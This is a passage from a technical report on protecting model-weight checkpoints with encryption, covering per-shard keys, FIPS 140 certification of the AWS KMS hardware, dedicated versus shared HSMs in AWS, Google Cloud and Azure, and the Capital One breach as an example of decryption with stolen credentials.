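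The leaked-key row makes keys that each cover little data look safer than they usually are. A server that runs the whole model needs all 1,600 data keys, so an intruder who can read its memory during loading can probably collect them all, and one who gets the master key needs only that. Separate keys help if a single key ends up in a log file, but deciding how much data the master key can unlock is more important.

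Separate keys are more useful when no machine needs the whole model. Suppose eight machines each hold an eighth of an 800 GB checkpoint. If KMS wraps a separate key for each eighth, labelled with the machine that may use it, an intruder on one machine can decrypt only that machine's 100 GB. This requires eight keys, far fewer than one per tensor, and works only if the machines don't hold a common master key.

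A program also doesn't need separate keys to read part of a checkpoint, because it can decrypt individual segments like Tink's. crypt4gh, a file standard for genetic data, supports both segments and separate keys. It encrypts data in 64 KB blocks, recommends a new data key for each file and allows different keys for different parts of a file.

Per-tensor encryption has a clear advantage when the file layout changes. To merge 160 shards into 16 files, the owner can copy the encrypted tensors with their wrapped keys and sign the new headers. The machine doing this needs the signing key but no decryption key. If the new layout cuts tensors into slices for different GPUs, the machine must decrypt them first. Often the files don't need to be rewritten, because each GPU's process can fetch the tensors it needs from the existing files.

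One KMS data key per checkpoint, with separate tensor or file keys below it, is a reasonable choice for most developers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also advises changing keys when a model moves from training to serving. A training machine that still holds the old key then can't decrypt the production copy.

### Binding shards to one checkpoint

An attacker with write access to the storage could replace shard 17 of the step 10,000 checkpoint with shard 17 from step 9,000. The weights may be similar enough for the mixed model to run without an obvious fault, but that shard's weights would lack the last 1,000 steps of training.

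By default, CryptoTensors doesn't prevent a shard from being swapped for one from an older checkpoint. Each signature covers only one shard's header, so the old shard's signature is still valid. The source code of CryptoTensors 0.2.3 passes no associated data to the cipher, so nothing in the ciphertext identifies the checkpoint. A separate master key for each checkpoint doesn't necessarily help, because the loader reads which master key to request from the old shard's header. The swap fails only if the loader requires the same master key for all 160 shards or isn't permitted to use the old key.

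Binding the model, the step and the tensor's name to each ciphertext as associated data would solve the problem. Omitting the shard number from that data would let the owner move encrypted tensors between files. Similarly, in the backup program Borg, a piece of data passes authentication only if Borg wrote it under the identifier that the reader requested.

CryptoTensors users can get much the same protection without changing the encryption. The header can hold free-form labels, which the signature covers. The training job can write the step and shard number there, and the loader can compare them with its own configuration after checking the signature. The library doesn't make this comparison unless the developer adds it.

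The alternative is a signed manifest that lists all 160 shards with a hash of each. A loader that checks the manifest will detect a shard that is missing, altered or from another training step. Hashing only the headers, which contain the tensors' tags, would be faster and is enough against an outsider. But someone who knows a data key can construct different ciphertext with the same AES-GCM tag, so protecting against insiders requires hashing the complete files.

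The manifest needs its own protection. Borg added a separate authentication code for its manifest in version 1.0.9, after a vulnerability that let an attacker replace the manifest. An old manifest remains valid for its own checkpoint, so the loader still needs a trustworthy source for the expected step number, as it does with KMS's encryption context.

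## What the FIPS 140 certificate of the AWS KMS hardware covers

Every AWS arrangement described so far depends on an HSM that customers can't open, and they can't read its firmware or send it commands directly. The main independent evidence about the device itself is its certificate under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules (devices or programs that encrypt, sign or generate keys). The vendor submits the module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against the standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

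AWS also publishes the module's 71-page *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024). It describes the module, its keys and its operators in enough detail to work out which steps in protecting a checkpoint take place inside the certified device.

### The four security levels

FIPS 140 has four levels, and each adds requirements to those of the level below. The table broadly follows the summary in Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*.

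| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms; no special physical protection |
| 2 | A case or seal that shows signs of tampering; operators log in by role |
| 3 | Detection of tampering and a response to it, such as erasing the keys; operators log in as individuals |
| 4 | Stronger protection against physical attack, including attacks that use abnormal temperatures or voltages |

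The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters most if someone steals an HSM. At Level 2, the owner can see from a broken seal that a thief has opened the case, but the thief may already have the keys. A Level 3 module erases its keys when the case is opened, so the thief can't recover them.

Environmental attacks overheat a chip or disturb its power supply until it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit. At Level 3, a vendor can either build in protection or show in tests that abnormal conditions don't compromise the module's security. Level 4 requires built-in protection. AWS's Level 3 module has some built-in protection, since it shuts down above 54 °C or if its supply voltage leaves the range of 10 to 14 volts.

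A module receives a separate level in each of several areas, such as physical security and self-tests, and the lowest of these becomes its overall level. An earlier certificate for the same product, NIST's *AWS Key Management Service HSM*, lists the module at Level 2 overall but at Level 3 in four areas, including physical security and operator login.

The 2024 policy lists the module at Level 3 in nine areas and marks three others "not applicable". One of the three is non-invasive security, which covers defences against side-channel attacks that deduce a key from a device's timing, power consumption or electromagnetic signals without breaking into it. AWS states that the module has no such defences, so the laboratory had none to test. A customer who knows only that the HSM is "Level 3" might wrongly assume that it has them.

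### Reading the certificate

NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024) covers hardware version 3.0 with firmware version 1.8.104. A different firmware version needs its own validation or an update to this one. Customers can't access the module, so they have to trust AWS to run the certified version on the HSMs that handle their requests.

The module works only in its approved mode, which limits it to algorithms the standard permits, so KMS customers don't have to worry about this setting. Many other HSMs let their owners turn the mode off. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) quotes a sales engineer at a large HSM vendor, who claimed that over 90 percent of customers who buy the certified option run their HSMs with it disabled. This figure is one unnamed person's estimate.

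AWS defines the certified boundary as the module's hard metal case, which has no removable cover. According to the description on the certificate, the module erases its keys as soon as it detects tampering, but the policy's section on physical security lists no sensor that would detect drilling. That section lists the case, which shows signs of tampering, and the shutdown at abnormal temperatures and voltages. AWS tells its staff to look for dents and drill marks when a module reboots unexpectedly or stops responding.

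Unplugging the module erases its keys, but an attacker who opened it with the power on would face fewer documented defences. The attacker would have to do this inside an AWS data center, and the validation does not cover the data center's guards and cameras.

Inside the module's case is a separate management controller, through which AWS staff can reach a serial console and check the power supply. Under the validation, AWS claims no security for several older algorithms that this controller uses, including one based on the hash function MD5. AWS says the controller operates completely independently of the rest of the module, and the validation relies on that separation.

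The most useful part of the policy is its list of keys. For each key, AWS specifies how the module creates it, where it is stored and in what form it can enter or leave. The root key can leave only in encrypted form, even when AWS copies it to another region. The laboratory could therefore check a specific claim, that no command returns an unencrypted root key.

In the column for the data key's use, AWS writes "Used outside of the module". The certificate covers how the data key is created but not what happens to it afterwards.

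The certificate also carries a caveat that NIST gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. This applies to root keys that developers generate elsewhere and import into KMS. If a developer generates a root key with a faulty random number generator, an attacker may be able to guess it, even if the key is stored in a certified HSM.

### What lies outside the case

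The next table follows the running example, an 800 GB checkpoint in 160 shards, from the root key to the GPUs.

| Part of the process | Inside the certified case? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Using the root key | Yes | The HSM |
| Generating, wrapping and unwrapping the data key | Yes | The HSM |
| Checking a job's permissions | No | The service host and the owner's access policy |
| Passing the data key to the job | No | The service host and the network encryption |
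| Holding the data key in memory | No | The job's machine |
| Encrypting and decrypting the 160 shards | No | The software library on that machine |
| Using the weights | No | The GPU server |

Level 3 requires operators to identify themselves individually, but the operators in the HSM's security policy are AWS's service hosts and employees, so the HSM does not identify the customer's user or job that is asking for a data key. It uses the digital signature on each command to check that the command comes from a host or AWS employee on its list. The service host checks whether the customer's evaluation job may use the root key. If the customer's key policy mistakenly lets all of the customer's employees decrypt, the HSM will unwrap the data key for any of them while still working as certified.

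The library that encrypts the shards can have its own certificate. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) lists two for AWS-LC, AWS's general-purpose cryptography library. US federal agencies have to check the library's validation separately, because the rules in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* require them to treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as plaintext.

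Under this rule, an agency would have to treat weights encrypted by CoreWeave's Tensorizer as unencrypted, even if a Level 3 HSM had wrapped the key, because Tensorizer uses XSalsa20-Poly1305, which NIST has not approved. Cryptographers consider the cipher strong, so the files would still be hard to read without the key. The rule usually doesn't bind a private AI developer unless a customer writes it into a contract.

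### From Level 2 to Level 3

The KMS HSMs had been at Level 2 overall since 2017, under the older standard FIPS 140-2. AWS's *Are KMS custom key stores right for you?* told customers who needed Level 3 overall to connect KMS to their own HSMs. In May 2023, AWS (2023) announced that the shared HSMs had reached Level 3 overall, still under FIPS 140-2. Certificate #4884, dated 18 November 2024, put them at Level 3 under FIPS 140-3.

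The second step probably changed less than the first. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the new standard takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and makes few major technical changes. AWS's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023) lists hardware version 3.0, the same as in 2024, so only the firmware version changed.

In its two regions in China, AWS uses HSMs certified by OSCCA, a Chinese authority, instead of under FIPS 140, so a developer who serves a model there can't rely on the FIPS certificate.

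### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list after 21 September 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change on that day. Federal agencies may keep using a module on the historical list in existing systems but shouldn't choose it for new ones. Moving a certificate to the list doesn't weaken the module or make checkpoints that are already encrypted less safe.

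AWS KMS already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate by then, #4884, but it was due to expire only eight weeks later, on 17 November 2026. It was an interim validation, which lasts two years instead of the usual five. NIST introduced interim validations in 2024 to shorten its queue. According to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, these certificates carry reduced assurance because reviewers examined the submissions less rigorously. A laboratory still tested AWS's module, but the government's check on the laboratory's work was lighter than usual.

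A vendor can extend an interim certificate to five years by submitting more documents, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), updated on 30 November, had three entries for the AWS KMS HSM, two under review and one awaiting resubmission. The list doesn't give their versions or show whether any would extend the old certificate. A developer whose contract requires a current validation should check the certificate's status in NIST's public database instead of relying on AWS's general description of the service as Level 3.

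### How long validation takes

According to Corsec, a consultancy that guides vendors through FIPS 140-3 validation, average waits for the government's part of the process ranged from 620 to 728 days, apparently in the months up to May 2024. Interim validation eased these delays somewhat, but the process is still slow. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, came out in April 2025 and received its certificate in November 2026, a gap Hurst puts at about 19 months.

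A laboratory must test a module before the government reviews it. A newer version of the AWS module entered testing on 15 April 2025 and stayed on the list of modules under test for at least 59 days, according to the *FIPS 140 IUT entry* from sec-certs, a project that collects certification records. Another version, on new hardware, entered testing in May 2026.

The queue may be getting shorter. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under active review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratories. NIST listed 181 modules in process at the end of November, though the two counts may not include exactly the same stages. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the work.

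### Two failures in certified products

In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, showed that they could take over a certified HSM remotely. They didn't name the manufacturer but said that large banks and cloud providers used its products. An attacker had to be able to send commands to the HSM but didn't need to log in.

The two researchers exploited errors in the firmware's handling of commands to extract every secret in the device, including its keys and the administrators' credentials. They also used a flaw in the firmware signature check to install modified firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates. The manufacturer released corrected firmware after they reported the flaws.

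The attack happened entirely inside the kind of boundary that FIPS 140 certifies, and the metal case didn't prevent it. A laboratory checks that a module's algorithms give the right answers and that its commands follow the documented rules, but it can't try every malformed command an attacker might invent.

A similar flaw in the AWS module would be harder to reach, because customers' requests go through the service hosts and the module accepts only signed commands. An attacker would probably have to take over a host first. A corrupt host can already read the data keys that pass through it (see the case on AWS KMS). With such a flaw, it might also extract the domain key and use it to decrypt any stored root key it could copy. AWS's policy closes one of the routes that Campana and Bédrune used, because the module doesn't load firmware while it is operating, unless an error in the firmware lets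 an attacker get around this restriction.

The second failure was EUCLEAK, a side channel that Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in September 2024. He found that the time a cryptography library by the chip maker Infineon took to create a signature varied slightly with secret values. An attacker had to obtain the device, open it, and measure its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes with several thousand euros' worth of equipment. From these signals, the attacker could compute the private key and make a working copy of the device.

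The flaw affected Yubico's YubiKey login devices and its small HSM, the YubiHSM 2. Yubico had replaced Infineon's library with its own in new devices before Roche published his work. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older devices remain vulnerable.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips passed about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that places more emphasis on side channels than FIPS 140 does. 808bits lists EUCLEAK among the flaws in FIPS-validated modules, along with ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation.

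EUCLEAK affects only one kind of signature, so it would not have exposed a checkpoint's root key, which is an AES key. It could expose signing keys like those that AWS's operators keep on hardware tokens, if the tokens contained the faulty library. AWS marks the area covering side-channel attacks "not applicable", so the certificate is no evidence that the HSMs would withstand someone who could measure their signals at close range. The protection comes from keeping such people out of the data center.

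### The case for certification

Certification is still useful despite these failures. Data keys have to be unpredictable, and customers can't see how the HSM generates its random numbers, but a laboratory can examine the generator and its source of randomness. The module also tests its own algorithms against known answers when it starts and about once a day after that. If a test fails, the module erases its keys and stops working.

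The validation also partly fills a gap left by the machine-checked proof of Almeida and colleagues, which doesn't cover AWS's code or hardware. The laboratory examined the actual device and its firmware, although testing, unlike a proof, can't rule out every error. Neither the validation nor the proof covers the service hosts.

For buyers, certification works best as a minimum requirement. 808bits criticises the programme but credits it with driving out a generation of products with worthless encryption, and still recommends buying only validated modules. The public documents also give owners details that the "Level 3" rating doesn't. AWS's policy shows that the module lacks side-channel defences and that data keys are used outside it.

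### Security patches and certified versions

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in firmware 1.8.104 that lets a service host extract root keys. AWS might be able to fix it within days, but the laboratory tested the old version, so HSMs running the fixed firmware would not be validated at first. If AWS waited for validation before deploying the fix, every root key in the service would remain exposed, perhaps for months.

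The programme has ways to reduce the delay. Corsec lists a revalidation route for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and NIST has also opened that route to interim certificates. One validation can cover several firmware versions, as AWS's 2023 policy did with 1.7.100, 1.7.102 and 1.7.103. But attackers may still learn of a flaw before even a short review ends.

FedRAMP leaves a similar decision to cloud providers whose new modules are still waiting for a certificate. They can stay on a historical module or switch early to one that NIST hasn't yet approved, and FedRAMP declines to recommend either. In both cases, they have to record the choice as an open vulnerability.

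The owner of a checkpoint should usually prefer the patched firmware, because a known way to extract root keys is a greater danger than a missing certificate. The argument for waiting is that a hurried patch can introduce a new error that an independent test might catch. But certification requirements can also cause errors. 808bits cites a certified YubiKey that was weaker than the consumer model because of a flaw in the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires.

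KMS customers can't make this choice because AWS decides which firmware its HSMs run. They can ask AWS how it handles emergency patches and whether it tells customers when an HSM runs firmware that NIST hasn't yet validated.

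## AWS CloudHSM and other dedicated modules compared with a shared service

A developer who doesn't want a root key in AWS's shared HSMs can move it to a dedicated HSM, which no other customer uses. AWS rents these out as CloudHSM. The developer can't choose the firmware because AWS manages it, as it does for the shared HSMs, but AWS says a CloudHSM module accepts only firmware signed with a key that AWS doesn't have.

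A dedicated module lets the developer control who administers the root key and cut off AWS's access to it. Whether this makes the weights safer is debatable. AWS's *Key stores* calls the shared service and its alternatives "equally secure" and advises customers to use their own HSMs only if a regulation requires it.

### Alternatives to the shared service

The smallest change is to import a root key into the shared service. The owner generates the key on its own equipment, encrypts it with a public key from a KMS HSM and uploads it. AWS explains that the HSM then decrypts the key and stores it under another key, so AWS controls an imported key as much as one it generated. The owner gains a backup outside AWS and can withdraw the key faster. KMS deletes an ordinary root key only after a waiting period, but it deletes imported key material as soon as the owner asks. The root key is then unusable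 until the owner imports the same material again.

The owner of an imported root key can't easily use a backup of it to unwrap data keys outside KMS. AWS's *Demystifying KMS keys operations, bring your own key (BYOK), custom key store* says that KMS has its own ciphertext format and that customers should assume only KMS can decrypt it. It also acknowledges that someone could write software to unpack the format. Someone who stole the backup might therefore be able to unwrap data keys without calling KMS, a risk that doesn't exist for a root key generated inside the HSM.

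The second option is a CloudHSM key store, in which KMS still receives the requests but the root key is in the owner's CloudHSM cluster. The owner creates an account called kmsuser on the cluster and gives KMS the password. According to AWS, KMS logs in, changes the password and stays logged in while the store is connected. When an evaluation job requests its data key, the KMS service host checks the job's permissions as usual and sends the request to the owner's cluster. The cluster unwraps the data key and returns it through the host.

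The owner can disconnect the store at any time, which stops KMS from using the root keys in it. The owner can also change the password, log in as kmsuser and manage the keys directly. This lets the owner check what KMS has created, but it also lets a dishonest cluster administrator delete a root key without passing KMS's permission checks.

An external key store keeps the root key outside AWS, for example in the owner's data center or another company's cloud. The owner runs a key manager, which may be an HSM or ordinary software, and a program called a proxy that passes requests to it from KMS. AWS's *External key stores* describes how KMS and the key manager each encrypt the data key in turn:

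inner ciphertext = Encrypt(KMS key, data key)

wrapped data key = Encrypt(external key, inner ciphertext)

To unwrap the data key, KMS sends the wrapped copy to the proxy. The owner's key manager removes the outer layer and a KMS HSM removes the inner one, so neither side can unwrap the key alone. The unencrypted data key never reaches the owner's key manager, but it does appear in the KMS HSM, on the service host and on the job's machine, as it does with an ordinary root key.

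The owner can add a separate permission check at the proxy. For instance, it could allow 160,000 unwraps during a planned deployment of the example's 1,000 servers and refuse all requests at other times. But the proxy receives requests only from KMS, so it probably couldn't detect a false request from a corrupt service host if it arrived at a plausible time.

The last option is to use a CloudHSM cluster without KMS. The loading software contacts the cluster through a standard programming interface, over a connection that AWS says it can't read. The data key then never passes through a service host. The developer has to write or buy the software that wraps and unwraps data keys, and must encrypt the shards on the client side, because S3 can't call the cluster.

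| Arrangement | Who runs the HSM | Who permits use of the root key | Who keeps backups of the root key | Where the data key is in plaintext before it reaches the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared KMS | AWS | KMS, under the owner's policy | AWS | KMS HSM and service host |
| Imported key | AWS | KMS, under the owner's policy | The owner | KMS HSM and service host |
| CloudHSM key store | AWS maintains it, the owner administers it | KMS, under the owner's policy, while the store is connected | AWS makes them, the owner manages them | The owner's cluster and service host |
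| External key store | The owner or its supplier | KMS, then the owner's proxy | The owner, for the external key | KMS HSM and service host |
| CloudHSM used directly | AWS maintains it, the owner administers it | The cluster, for users the owner has created | AWS makes them, the owner manages them | The owner's cluster |

AWS has an account on every CloudHSM module, which it uses to monitor the hardware, make encrypted backups and export audit logs. AWS says this account gives it no access to the keys.

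### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's closest equivalent divides the work differently, with Google operating the hardware and the owner's administrators controlling it by vote. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes an instance as a cluster of partitions, or isolated sections, on several HSMs. "Single-tenant" therefore seems to apply to the partition, and other customers may have partitions on the same device.

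Each administrator holds a private key that Google never sees. An owner with five administrators can require three of them to approve any change to the instance. One administrator proposes the change, three sign it, and someone must carry it out within 24 hours of the proposal. The minimum is two approvers, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*.

These votes cover administration, such as disabling or deleting the instance or replacing an administrator's key, but not the use of root keys. Requiring votes for that would be impractical, since 1,000 servers couldn't wait for three people every time they loaded a model. Without them, however, an intruder with one server's credentials doesn't need anyone's approval to use the root keys.

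Disabling the instance withdraws Google's access to the partitions and makes every root key in them unusable. Google also disables an instance automatically if the administrators don't vote to refresh it at least every 120 days. An owner who has lost too many administrators' keys can't hold that vote, and Google says it can't help. The owner then has at most 120 days to unwrap every checkpoint's data key and rewrap it under a root key elsewhere.

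Customers who want a physical HSM to themselves can buy one and have Google house it. Google Cloud (2024) offers two such services. The larger, Bare Metal Rack HSM, requires at least four new HSMs across at least two regions.

Microsoft's Azure also has two single-tenant services. In Managed HSM, Microsoft runs the hardware, and the customer holds the keys to the security domain, an encrypted copy of the module's secrets. The customer decides how many key holders must cooperate to restore the module from that copy. Azure Cloud HSM is closer to AWS CloudHSM because the customer administers the cluster. Microsoft charges for each cluster by the hour.

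### The time and cost of 160,000 unwraps

A dedicated HSM handles far fewer requests than the shared service. This matters when all 1,000 servers load 160 separately keyed shards at once.

The quota of 1,800 requests per second for custom key stores is fixed if the store uses CloudHSM. For external key stores, AWS gives conflicting information on whether customers can have it raised. The owner's equipment may be too slow to reach the quota anyway. AWS's *Monitor external key stores* recommends a key manager that can handle 1,800 requests per second, but Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports much lower speeds. Thales, which sells HSMs and key managers, simulated encryption requests from KMS and counted how many its products could answer within AWS's limit of 250 milliseconds each.

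For CloudHSM used directly, AWS publishes speeds only for digital signatures. Two modules can make about 2,000 RSA signatures per second. Unwrapping a data key that was wrapped with an RSA public key takes the same kind of calculation as signing, so it should run at a similar speed, and the table uses that estimate. The table's fixed prices are for 31 days in AWS's Northern Virginia region, at AWS's rate of $1.60 per module per hour.

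| Arrangement | Requests per second | Time for 160,000 unwraps | Fixed monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared KMS, with or without an imported key | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.6 to 16 s | $1 |
| CloudHSM key store, two modules | 1,800 | 89 s | $2,382 |
| CloudHSM used directly, two modules | About 2,000 | 80 s | $2,381 |
| External key store, two key managers and two HSMs | 408 | 6.5 min | $1, plus the owner's equipment |
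| External key store, one key manager and two HSMs | 212 | 12.6 min | $1, plus the owner's equipment |

Both external rows come from tests in which the simulated requests started in AWS, the key managers ran in Google's cloud and the HSMs were on Thales's premises. Distance accounts for much of the delay. A single key manager with one HSM handled 500 requests per second when everything was in one laboratory, but only 239 when Thales spread the parts across the three sites. A second HSM didn't help until Thales added a second key manager. The tests used an older version of the software, so current products may be faster.

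Thales's key manager was also much faster without an HSM. In a laboratory test with eight processor cores, it answered 2,646 requests per second using keys held in software and 969 using keys held in an HSM. An owner who needs more speed may therefore choose software keys. The root key would then be outside AWS, but without the hardware protection it had in the shared service.

A better solution is to make fewer requests. If one KMS data key serves as the master key for the whole checkpoint, as suggested in the CryptoTensors case, the fleet needs only 1,000 unwraps, which even the slowest arrangement in the table can handle in about 5 seconds. S3's server-side encryption increases the number of requests. Without a Bucket Key, fetching the shards in 100 MB parts takes 8 million requests, which would keep the faster external store busy for 5.4 hours. AWS tells customers not to use either kind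 of custom key store for high-volume S3 work.

AWS requires two active modules to create keys in a CloudHSM key store, and recommends at least two for any production system. Loading the whole fleet once takes 160,000 requests, which cost 48 cents through shared KMS, so the rent for two modules would pay for about 5,000 full loads. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists a single-tenant instance at $3,500 a month, with no charge per request. Google charges $0.03 per 10,000 requests for shared HSM keys, so $3,500 would pay for 1.17 billion requests, or about 7,300 full loads. No developer is likely to load the fleet that often, but neither sum is large for a company that runs 1,000 GPU servers. The cost of staff to look after dedicated HSMs is probably a stronger argument against using them.

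### Legal orders

A court or an intelligence agency might order a cloud provider to help it read a customer's checkpoint. The country's law determines what the court or agency can demand, but the location of the root key affects how much the provider can help.

If AWS is right that nobody can export a root key from shared KMS in plaintext, AWS couldn't comply with a court order to hand one over. An order to unwrap a specific data key would be harder to refuse on technical grounds, because the HSM can perform that operation and AWS's service hosts control which requests reach it. AWS states that KMS uses a customer's key only for requests that the customer or a delegate has authorized, but that describes how AWS runs the service today, and a court might be able to make AWS change it.

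A CloudHSM key store does little to keep AWS from the data keys while it is connected, because KMS is logged in and can use the cluster to unwrap them. Disconnecting the store ends that session, but AWS still has the kmsuser password in encrypted form. The owner can make sure AWS is locked out by disconnecting the store and then changing the password.

With an external key store, AWS can't unwrap a stored data key without the owner's key manager. The authorities would therefore have to approach the owner or the company that hosts the key manager. The owner would then usually learn of the order, which might not happen if AWS could comply alone. This matters most when the owner and the provider are in different countries. If both are American, an American court can order the owner to decrypt the checkpoint wherever the root key is kept.

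None of these arrangements protects against an order that targets a running job. If the evaluation job runs on an AWS machine, the authorities could try to make AWS copy the data key or the weights from that machine's memory. With an external key store, KMS also sees the data key, because KMS itself removes the last layer of encryption.

### More work and more ways to fail

AWS promises that keys in the shared service will be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. It makes no such promise for custom key stores. It also can't do much to repair them, because it has little insight into a customer's cluster and can't troubleshoot the network beyond its own. If the owner loses the credentials for a CloudHSM cluster, AWS can't recover the keys. (The Codefinger case covers outages and lost keys.)

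Deleting a checkpoint's root key may not make the checkpoint permanently unreadable. When an owner deletes a key in a CloudHSM key store, KMS tries to delete it from the cluster, but AWS warns that the owner may have to remove leftover copies from the cluster and its backups by hand. Until then, anyone who can restore a backup may be able to recover the root key. In an external key store, the owner can make the checkpoint unreadable by deleting either the external key or the KMS key, since unwrapping the data key requires both, so a mistake with either key is also enough to lose the checkpoint.

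Customers with dedicated modules have to deal with even routine hardware changes. For example, the FIPS 140 certificate for an older type of CloudHSM module was due to move to NIST's historical list on 4 January 2026, and AWS advised customers to switch to a newer type.

HashiCorp, which makes software for managing secrets, reports in *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* that the newer modules were slow to log users in, especially when many clients connected at once. A fleet of 1,000 servers that used the cluster directly would create this kind of load at every deployment. AWS released a firmware fix in December 2025, but HashiCorp says that owners of existing clusters also had to reset their users' passwords. Customers of the shared service don't have to handle these login delays, firmware fixes or password resets.

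### Which attackers a dedicated HSM stops

AWS's advice against CloudHSM key stores is fairly credible, since AWS earns about $2,400 a month from the smallest one and very little from an ordinary root key. Its advice against external key stores deserves more caution, because those stores make customers less dependent on AWS. AWS also says that it loses all access to the root key if the owner disconnects an external store. Shared KMS has no equivalent, which weakens AWS's claim that all the options are equally secure.

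For the most common attacks, though, AWS is largely right. An intruder who steals an evaluation job's credentials can get the data key unwrapped in any of these arrangements. An external key store might block the intruder if its proxy limits the number or timing of requests, but one request at a busy time may be enough to decrypt a whole checkpoint. An intruder who controls one of the 1,000 servers can take the data key or the weights from its memory, whichever HSM unwrapped the key.

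A dedicated HSM helps protect against attackers inside the provider. An attacker who stole the AWS KMS domain key could decrypt any stored root keys they had copied. They couldn't decrypt a root key in the owner's CloudHSM cluster or external key manager this way, because AWS doesn't store those keys under its domain key. A dedicated HSM also gives the owner better protection against a flaw that exposes every key in the shared HSMs.

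That protection is worth little if the attacker can also get into the provider's GPU servers. To exclude the provider altogether, the owner would have to unwrap the data key and decrypt the weights on machines the provider doesn't control. A developer with its own GPU servers could do this by storing only encrypted shards in S3 and using an HSM on its own premises directly. An external key store would be the wrong choice for that developer, because it would send every data key through AWS for no benefit. (The Weight Custody Manifest case looks at hardware that aims to protect weights on machines the provider does control.)

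For a developer who has to run models in AWS, an external key store is most useful for protecting checkpoints that are not in use. Suppose a training run leaves 500 checkpoints in S3 and the servers use only the last one. The owner can wrap the data keys for the other 499 under an external root key and connect the store only when someone needs an old checkpoint. While the store is disconnected, an attacker with full access to AWS's systems could copy the 499 checkpoints but not decrypt them, provided no data key had already leaked. The store's low capacity hardly matters for so few requests, and the checkpoint in daily use can stay under an ordinary root key in shared KMS.

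## The Capital One breach, decryption with valid credentials and the audit log

In March 2019, an intruder copied the personal data of about 106 million people from the cloud storage of the American bank Capital One. The bank had encrypted the files, but the intruder could read them using credentials that the cloud accepted. Neither a shared nor a dedicated HSM prevents this kind of theft, because a request made with stolen credentials looks like any other. But an HSM forces the intruder to keep requesting use of the root key, so the owner can cut off access and check the log.

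### The theft and its discovery

Capital One kept its data in storage rented from AWS. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, FBI agent Martini (2019) described how the intruder got in. A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers, and the intruder used that access to obtain credentials for a role. The role's name contained "WAF", which usually stands for web application firewall, a program that filters a website's traffic. The role could also list the bank's storage buckets and read files in some of them.

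| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone tries to reach the bank's data through a commercial VPN |
| 22 and 23 March | The intruder lists the buckets and copies files |
| 21 April | The intruder lists the buckets again and records more than 700 names |
| 17 July | An outsider emails the bank about a file on GitHub that contains the list |
| 19 July | The bank confirms the theft |
| 29 July | The FBI arrests Paige Thompson, and the bank announces the breach |

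Thompson had worked on S3 as an engineer. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), an appeals ruling on her sentence, she took credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30. In June 2019, she sent messages about the data to a security professional, who told the bank. The theft had gone undetected for 117 days, and might have stayed hidden much longer without those messages.

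The stolen data totaled nearly 30 GB, according to Krebs on Security (2019). It included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 1 million Canadian social insurance numbers. In February 2021, the bank reported finding the Social Security numbers of another 4,678 customers in the data, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*.

Capital One (2019) said that it encrypted its data as standard but that the unauthorized access "also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not say what kind of encryption it used. If S3 managed the keys, S3 would have decrypted the files for anyone with permission to read them. If Capital One used its own KMS keys, the role the intruder used must also have had permission to use those keys. Either way, the encryption worked as designed, and the intruder didn't have to steal a key.

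The bank had also replaced most Social Security and account numbers with substitute values, and turning these back into the real numbers required different keys from those that encrypted the files. This kept more than 99 percent of the Social Security numbers secret, and it worked because whatever used the role didn't need the real numbers. A server that runs a whole model needs all of its weights, so the owner can't withhold the most valuable ones in the same way.

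### The HSM as a decryption oracle

In cryptography, a decryption oracle is a system that decrypts messages on request without revealing its key. An HSM behind a KMS is one by design, and the access policy specifies who may use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) accused Thompson of implicitly passing off her commands as those of users with permission to send them. AWS's servers could check only whether the credentials were valid and what they allowed.

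An intruder who steals the credentials of an evaluation job with read access to the 800 GB checkpoint could download the shards and the wrapped data key from S3, have KMS unwrap the key as it would for the job, and decrypt the shards on his own machine. If S3 encrypted the shards, he would only have to download them, because S3 would decrypt them first. The checkpoint is 27 times the size of the data stolen from Capital One, but downloading it over a 1-gigabit connection would take only 1.8 hours.

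An intruder who controls the job itself can steal the weights without taking its credentials elsewhere. A malicious software package in the evaluation code could wait until the job has loaded the checkpoint and then copy the weights from memory. The job's request to KMS would be genuine. An engineer allowed to start evaluation jobs could do the same.

### Storm-0558 and a stolen signing key

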